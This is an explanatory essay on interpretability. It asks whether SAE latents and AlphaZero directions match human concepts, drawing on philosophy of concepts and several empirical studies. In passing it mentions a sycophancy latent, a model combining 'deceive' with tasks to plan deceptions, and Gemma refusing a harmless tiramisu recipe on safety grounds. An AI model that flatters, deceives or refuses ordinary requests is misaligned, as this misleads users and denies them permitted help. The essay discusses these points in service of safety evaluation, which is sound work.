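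Categories defined by a goal, such as things to take from a burning house, also need a different test of typicality. The best example of that category is whatever is most precious and easiest to carry, and it needn't resemble the average member. A better test would keep the object the same and change the goal. A feature that represents the category should respond strongly to a box of family photographs when the text mentions a fire and weakly when it mentions a garage sale.

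An analyst may not find a latent for a category like "things to take from a burning house", because an SAE's dictionary is fixed once training ends, whereas people can invent a new category in a moment. A model might build the category from existing latents for value, weight and danger, so the lack of a dedicated latent is poor evidence that the model can't use it.

### Three ways to be right or wrong

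We need to know what would make a concept correct before we test whether a feature represents it correctly. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) distinguishes three sources of correctness.

Some concepts can be checked against the physical and social world as experts describe it. Someone who thinks that spiders are insects is mistaken, however many people agree. Philosophers dispute whether the mistake is in the concept or only in a belief about spiders. Other concepts can be checked against how a community uses its words and rules. For a London jury on which Hampton served, "receiving stolen goods" required that the accused had the property, that it had been stolen and that the accused knew it was stolen. A person may also have a private category, such as a certain way of walking, that can be checked only against their own experience.

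One word can be subject to more than one of these standards, and everyday usage often breaks the rules of logic. People agree that a child's car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture. In one of Hampton's studies, half of the participants agreed that a mushroom was "either a fruit or a vegetable", although only 10% called it a vegetable and none called it a fruit. A feature that closely matched everyday concepts would reproduce these inconsistencies, but one that matched a botanist's concepts would not. A "fish" latent that responds weakly to whales succeeds by the standards of biology but may fail by the standards of ordinary typicality, since people rate whales as more typical of fish than their membership in the category warrants.

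Hampton concludes that concepts serve too many functions to have a common structure. Unlike Machery, he would keep the word.

### Features that represent statements or attitudes

Some features may not represent concepts of any kind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts from propositions, which can be true or false, and from attitudes towards propositions, such as believing or wanting something. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A safety check also has to identify the model's attitude to the proposition, because representing that a war has started is different from having a war as a goal.

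Chalmers applies this distinction to the latents researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge plausibly represents a concept, but one for unsafe code may represent the proposition that the code is unsafe. A latent for uncertainty might represent an attitude of the model. The latent for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, may correspond to a behavioural tendency, since a model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

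A latent labelled "unsafe code" should respond differently depending on whether the label refers to a concept or a proposition.

| Text | Concept of unsafe code | Proposition that this code is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| An essay about why unsafe code is common | Active | Inactive |
| A program with a security hole | Active | Active |
| The repaired program, with a note that it is no longer unsafe | Active | Inactive |

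An analyst who tested only programs with security holes couldn't tell the concept from the tendency. To distinguish them for sycophancy, the analyst can compare a history of flattery at royal courts, which should activate the concept, with a reply in which the model praises a terrible poem, which should activate the tendency.

Researchers have found proposition-like information in small, controlled settings. Chalmers describes a 2023 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play Othello. They could read from its activations whether a given square held a black tile. When they edited the activations to represent a white tile instead, the network's moves changed to suit the edited board. This is good evidence that the network represents the state of the board and uses that representation. But the method depends on knowing the true state of the board, and it isn't obvious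 how to extend the method to goals.

### Must a concept combine freely?

Propositions again raise the question of how concepts combine. Weiskopf counts a representation as a concept partly because it can combine with any other concept. Someone who can think that Greg lives in Italy and that Alice lives in Japan can also think that Greg lives in Japan.

A network needs fewer features if it can combine them freely. With 100 names and 50 countries, there are 5,000 propositions about who lives where. A network with a separate feature for each proposition would need 5,000 features, while one that could combine names with countries would need only 150, plus some way of recording which name goes with which country. In a 2024 study that Chalmers also describes, Feng and colleagues found evidence that a model combines features in this way. They trained separate classifiers to detect names and countries,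 and used a third to work out which ones the model had linked.

To test recombination, an analyst could find the features for "Greg" and "Japan" in sentences where they never occur together, then check whether both remain active and affect the answer in "Greg lives in Japan". Many SAE latents might do poorly on this test, because Bolik and colleagues found that many of a noun's latents disappeared after an adjective.

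A feature that fails such a test may still be a concept, however. Machery considers the requirement arbitrary. If some of a person's prototypes combined with most others but not all, and otherwise worked exactly like the rest, it would be odd to deny that they are concepts. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, also thinks that free recombination need not be essential. He starts from examples of concepts, the representations people use in deliberate thought, which seem to recombine freely. If it turned out that they didn't, we would have been wrong about one of their properties, but they would still be what we meant by "concepts".

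Shea regards "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined in several ways. A narrow definition requires only that concepts can combine with one another, while a broader one adds everything else that human thinking involves, such as working memory and simulated experience. He recommends stating which attributes we mean and what they explain. Recombination matters to a safety examiner because it explains how a model that can combine "deceive" with any person or task can plan deceptions that never appeared in its training data.

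### Justice has no outline

Most of the classic experiments used birds, fruit and furniture, and their methods don't transfer easily to abstract concepts. Justice, for example, has no outline to average and no muscle movements to describe. According to theories of grounded cognition, people understand abstract words through experience. "Art" may remind someone of a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe.

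*The Grounding Gap* gives a reason to expect models to differ from people here. When models listed what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, they mentioned emotions and inner states less often than people did and relied more on associations between words. Larger models were no closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. Models did better when they rated words on named aspects of experience, and the choice of words doesn't explain the difference. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, they reached 78.4% of the highest agreement with people that the human data allow when rating words, but only 31.8% when generating properties.

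The researchers also searched two Gemma 3 models for SAE latents that followed the human ratings. For most aspects of experience, the best latent had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the ratings. These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because the best of many candidates is likely to match partly by chance. But changing the latents also had the expected effects on one model's writing. Raising the best latent for social content increased the share of social properties by 14.7 percentage points. Some of the latents also responded to words outside their category.

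People's concept of justice draws on situations and feelings as well as related words such as "court" and "law". An analyst who tested a "justice" latent only on those words might conclude too soon that it represents what people mean by justice. A better test would include a story in which a child gets a smaller slice of cake than her brother, with no mention of justice or fairness. Without such cases, the analyst would be testing only the word associations that models already rely on too heavily.

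### Pluralism and the danger of an easy pass

These differences support pluralism, the view that the right standard depends on the kind of concept or on the purpose of the explanation. A pluralist would test a label like "stripes" by comparing appearances, "influenza" by testing causes, and "things to take from a burning house" by changing the goal. Chalmers is also a pluralist about explanation. He thinks an account of a model's algorithm may predict its behaviour better, while an account of its goals and beliefs may be easier to understand and give the reasons for its actions.

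The obvious worry is that with enough standards, any feature will pass one of them. Suppose an analyst has k unrelated tests and a meaningless feature has a 5% chance of passing each. The probability that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is about 26% for six tests. In a dictionary of 73,728 meaningless latents, about 3,700 would pass any one test, but about 19,500 would pass at least one of the six. Real tests overlap, so the true increase would be smaller, but the direction is the same.

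Goal-made categories make the problem worse, because people can easily think of a purpose after seeing the examples. Feature C fires on wet pavement, a wedding party and a close-up of a keyboard. Perhaps these are scenes where a photographer should turn off the flash, since wet ground and shiny keys reflect it and wedding guests may dislike it. This explanation fits all three photographs, but someone could invent many others in a few minutes that might fit too.

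Pluralists can reply that the analyst must state, before looking at the results, what the feature is supposed to represent, which test suits a concept of that kind and which result would count against it. The chance that a meaningless feature passes then stays at 5%. The test must also use new examples. To support the idea about the flash, C would have to fire on a shop window at night and a sleeping baby, and stay inactive on a backlit portrait, where a flash would help. If C failed, the analyst could propose another label but would need more photographs to test it.

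An analyst can name a test in advance and still choose an undemanding one. The analyst could correctly predict that feature A will pass a test of visual likeness, but that result would not be evidence that stripes explain the network's answers. The analyst would have to name a test of functional role to get that evidence.

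## Features that match no human concept

The tests so far all come from theories of how people think. Feature C fails most of them, but removing it reliably changes the network's answer, so the tests may be at fault. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo won its second game against the champion Lee Sedol after astonishing commentators with move 37. If its network had recognised some general pattern on the board, no human player had a word for it, and a researcher who accepted only features that match human concepts would have discarded it.

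### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, divide concepts into those people and machines share, those only people have and those only machines have. They expect even the shared ones to differ on closer inspection. For example, in 2017 OpenAI researchers found a unit, later known as the "sentiment neuron", that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it its own label, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

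They propose coining words for the concepts that people and machines don't share. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word w to a language model, with its own embedding E (the list of numbers that represents the word), and collect prompts that contain w. Each prompt x comes with a response they want, y⁺, and one they don't want, y⁻. Training then looks for the embedding that minimises the average of

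L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where L is a penalty that shrinks as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻. Only E changes, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

They trained three such words for Gemma, a Google language model. One replaced "ensure" in requests like "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma never met the length limits in the test instructions with "ensure", but often did with the new word.

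The researchers used another new word to ask Gemma for variety, and tested it by having Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69% chance of finding the number within ten tries. Without the new word, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries, close to the 2/9 = 22% maximum for guessing only two numbers. The new word raised Gemma's chance substantially.

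The third word stood for response quality as scored by Gemma. Gemma generated several responses to each instruction and scored them, and the researchers used the best and worst as y⁺ and y⁻. When prompts used the new word to ask for "extremely" good responses, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not" good ones, the average was 3.2, and Gemma refused one such request, for a tiramisu recipe, on safety grounds. The new word combined with "not" much as an ordinary adjective would, even though the training prompts hadn't asked for its opposite.

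Only the third word is relevant to concepts that people lack, since length and variety are human ideas that the researchers taught to the model. The evidence from it is weak. The experiment compares the new word with its own negation, so it doesn't show that the word conveys anything more than "good" would. The researchers also easily described the responses in English, as effusive and rich in language.

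Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long English description may be able to capture any machine concept, but they argue that long descriptions are too clumsy to build on. Without the word "house", nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, but conceding that a description may exist weakens the claim in their title. If one does exist, people could understand the concept with their existing vocabulary, only less conveniently.

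Hewitt and colleagues think the gap will widen once machines outperform people, because people can't yet describe skills they don't have.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a better place to look for machine concepts, because the best programs have beaten the best people for decades and it is fairly easy to check whether a move is good. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

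AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with ones it considered worse, on the assumption that some concept explained the preference. They looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation and zₜ⁻ is the activation after t moves of a worse one. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

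Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the preferred continuation passes through (2, 5) and (3, 6) while a worse one passes through (4, 1) and (5, 2). The direction (0, 1) meets the condition because 5 > 1 and 6 > 2, but (1, 0) doesn't because 2 < 4.

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers used only positions where two versions of it, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then filtered the directions in two ways.

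**Teachability.** For each direction, they collected prototypes, which here means positions where the same inequality holds. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. They kept the direction only if this training improved the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the directions.

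**Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, once using positions from grandmasters' games and once using positions from AlphaZero's own. They kept a direction only if rebuilding it with the main directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, regardless of how many were used. This removed another 27.1%.

Out of 1,000 directions, 24 would pass the teachability filter, and about 17 of those would also pass the novelty filter. The novelty filter compares games, so it can't detect an idea that a player has had but that doesn't appear in the sampled games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones.

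### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles took part in the human study. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each round usually had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

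| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but that mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, though it is less certain than they suggest.

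In one puzzle, for example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance exposed the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for AlphaZero in one continuation. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice surprised the grandmaster. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before training and two of four afterwards.

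The study had no control group, so the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for such moves. But the scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

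### Teachability as a standard

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They test for teachability, meaning whether someone who lacks the concept can learn it and then do better at the task. A feature can therefore qualify even if nobody has the concept yet, whereas the other standards rule out anything new because they require a match with concepts people already have.

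A person can pass the test without being able to describe the concept. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a given concept have in common. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as exemplar theory describes, but they had to solve new puzzles, so memorising alone wouldn't have been enough. People could memorise an arbitrary list, such as the nine cards in Medin and Schaffer's experiment.

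The result depends on the learner. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because AlphaZero's ideas might lie within their zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can manage with help but not alone. A beginner shown the same puzzles would probably learn nothing. People may also be unable to learn some concepts that one version of AlphaZero can teach another.

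Learners may also acquire a different concept from the one the feature represents. Several ideas can lead to the same move, just as "plane" and "shiny tube" can fit the same photographs. Better scores show that the examples taught the players something useful, but an analyst would still need causal tests to show that the network uses it.

### Concepts as sets of inputs

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a formal account in which a concept is a set of inputs, so a machine concept needs no learner. "Bird" is the set of inputs that show birds, and the inputs on which a latent fires are also a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. The question is then how well the two sets match.

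Let C be a human concept and let θ be the set of inputs on which a latent fires. Zhang and colleagues define three grades of match:

- **Detection:** the latent fires on every member of C, apart from exceptions that have zero probability. It may fire on other things too.
- **Separation:** within the data, the latent fires on every member of C and on nothing else.
- **Approximation:** the mismatch between C and θ is at most some chosen amount ε, even when the comparison includes points in activation space that the data never reach.

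The mismatch is the total probability of the members of C that the latent misses and the non-members on which it fires.

In an example with ten inputs, an analyst's data consist of eight pictures, of a robin, a sparrow, an eagle, a duck, a bat, a trout, a chair and a table. The other two inputs are pictures of a drone and a kite, which are unlike anything in the data. The human concept is "bird". The test of approximation weights all ten pictures equally, and the analyst tolerates a mismatch of ε = 0.1.

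| The latent fires on | Detects "bird"? | Separates "bird"? | Mismatch over all ten | Approximates "bird"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four birds, bat, drone, kite | Yes | No | 3/10 = 0.3 | No |
| Four birds, drone, kite | Yes | Yes | 2/10 = 0.2 | No |
| Four birds | Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Robin, sparrow, eagle | No | No | 1/10 = 0.1 | Yes |

The latent in the top row detects "bird" without approximating it. An analyst who checked only whether it fires on birds would give it a perfect score, but a latent that fires on every input would get the same score for every concept. The latent in the next row looks perfect on the data and fails only on the drone and the kite. The latent in the bottom row misses the duck but still counts as approximating "bird", so approximation is stricter than detection only if ε is small enough.

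Zhang and colleagues compared latents with human concepts on the simple task of recognising the first letter of a word or word fragment, using 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the fragments starting with it. The fragments that the latent fired on came close to matching those starting with the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". It seemed to respond to something like "a b near the start", which is close to the human concept but not the same.

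On this account, whether a unit seems confused depends on the observer's vocabulary. One unit in an image classifier fires on both cats and cars, and researchers used to cite it as an example of a unit with two unrelated meanings. Zhang and colleagues recount that Nick Cammarata argued in 2026 that it detects a single shape that cats and cars share. If so, the unit seems confused only to someone who has words for cats and cars but not for the shape.

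The account is useful for measuring mismatches, but it doesn't distinguish the sets that matter from the rest. Ten inputs form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, and all of them are concepts by this definition. When Zhang and colleagues combined latents, some of the resulting sets had a clear meaning. For example, a latent for forms of "add" and one for sorting verbs were both active on "add", "insert" and "delete". Other combinations had no meaning that the researchers could identify, even though the latents fired together 18 times as often as expected.

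### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

A human standard may also lead researchers to use their tools for the wrong purpose. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are poor at acting on concepts specified in advance but good at finding ones nobody has specified.

Much of the evidence that SAEs do badly comes from tasks that start with a known concept. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE latents with raw activations on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on the latents were no better than those trained on the activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using an SAE to detect it. Asking the model to mention a concept also worked better than raising the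 value of the matching latent.

Peng and colleagues suggest two reasons. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so it can't be a better basis for detecting a concept. And developers train language models to follow instructions, so a prompt is an effective way to get a concept into the output. Neither advantage helps when nobody knows which concept to look for. In one of Peng and colleagues' positive examples, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on news headlines and picked out the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with each headline. This gave them new ideas to test.

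The argument supports using SAEs to find concepts beyond an analyst's own list, but not dropping the human standard. Peng and colleagues count only concepts that ordinary language can describe, so their discoveries are ones like "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", which any reader can understand. These concepts were unknown only in the sense that nobody had thought to look for them.

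### The case for a human standard

Marconato and colleagues built their 2023 framework on the premise that an explanation must be understandable to someone. They define interpretability as the ability of a machine and a *particular* person to communicate, so a feature is interpretable only relative to that person's own concepts. Those concepts may differ from the real causes of what the person sees. For example, an apple looks ripe because of biological processes that few people understand, but almost everyone understands "red".

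To decide whether a person can safely use their own word for a feature, Marconato and colleagues imagine giving the person a set of knobs, one for each of their concepts, and letting them watch the machine's features as they turn the knobs. A feature can take over a concept's name if it meets two conditions:

- as long as that concept stays the same, changing the others doesn't affect the feature
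- turning up the concept always moves the feature in the same direction, at least on average

Suppose a person describes apples using the concepts *redness*, r, and *size*, s, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A feature equal to 2r + 1 can be called "redness". A feature equal to r + s can't, because it rises with the apple's size even when the colour stays the same. A feature equal to (r − 5)² depends only on redness, but it equals 4 at both r = 3 and r = 7, so the person couldn't use it to tell a pale apple from a dark one.

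By this standard, AlphaZero's concepts were not interpretable to the grandmasters before the study. But the framework allows a person's concepts to change. If a grandmaster has learned one of AlphaZero's concepts, the learned concept is one more variable to manipulate, and the same two conditions can show whether it matches AlphaZero's feature. Teachability therefore extends the human standard more than it competes with it.

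In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state the hope behind this as the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they do well on data they haven't seen. They argue that trying to explain how networks work is hopeless without it. That makes the principle a precondition for the research, but doesn't make it true. The chess study is evidence for it in a few cases, but the concepts were selected for being teachable, and the players were among the strongest in the world. The 97.6% of directions that were discarded aren't evidence against it, because Schut and colleagues expected many of their directions to represent familiar ideas or to apply to only one position.

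Ayonrinde and Jaburi also doubt that anyone can study a network without bringing in human assumptions and goals. A researcher who trains an SAE assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. The best explanation also depends on its purpose, because someone who has to guarantee a model's safety needs more detail than someone who wants to adjust its tone. If researchers gave up human concepts as a standard, they would still make these choices but would find them harder to notice.

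Defenders of machine concepts can answer that a familiar explanation may be false. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation can be intuitive and fit what researchers observe without representing the network's actual computation. They also consider it an open question whether a network has only one correct description. Requiring explanations to make sense to people protects against ones nobody can use, but an analyst who relies on that requirement alone may prefer a familiar explanation to an accurate one.

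### Is feature C a machine concept?

Feature C fires on wet pavement, a wedding party and a close-up of a keyboard. Hewitt and colleagues would say that English may lack a word for C. They would coin one, perhaps "glarn", and try to learn what it means by using it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the inputs that activate C form a concept, and we could measure how far it is from "wet" or "shiny". Neither approach helps us judge whether C is worth learning about, which depends on how C affects the network's answers.

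Those who favour a human standard would reply that "glarn" is so far only a label for a list. Nobody can use it to understand why the network called a photograph dangerous, and in Marconato and colleagues' framework, a person has no concept they could vary to change C predictably.

The two sides could agree on an experiment. One group of volunteers would study photographs on which C fires strongly or not at all, along with the network's answers. Another group would study random photographs and the network's answers to them. Both groups would then predict the network's answers to new photographs, some of which activate C. If the first group did better on the photographs that activate C, then C would be a concept that people can learn, even if none of the volunteers could define it. Otherwise, C would remain uninterpretable to those volunteers. Other people might still learn it, or better examples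 might help, but an examiner deciding whether the network was safe could not rely on that possibility.
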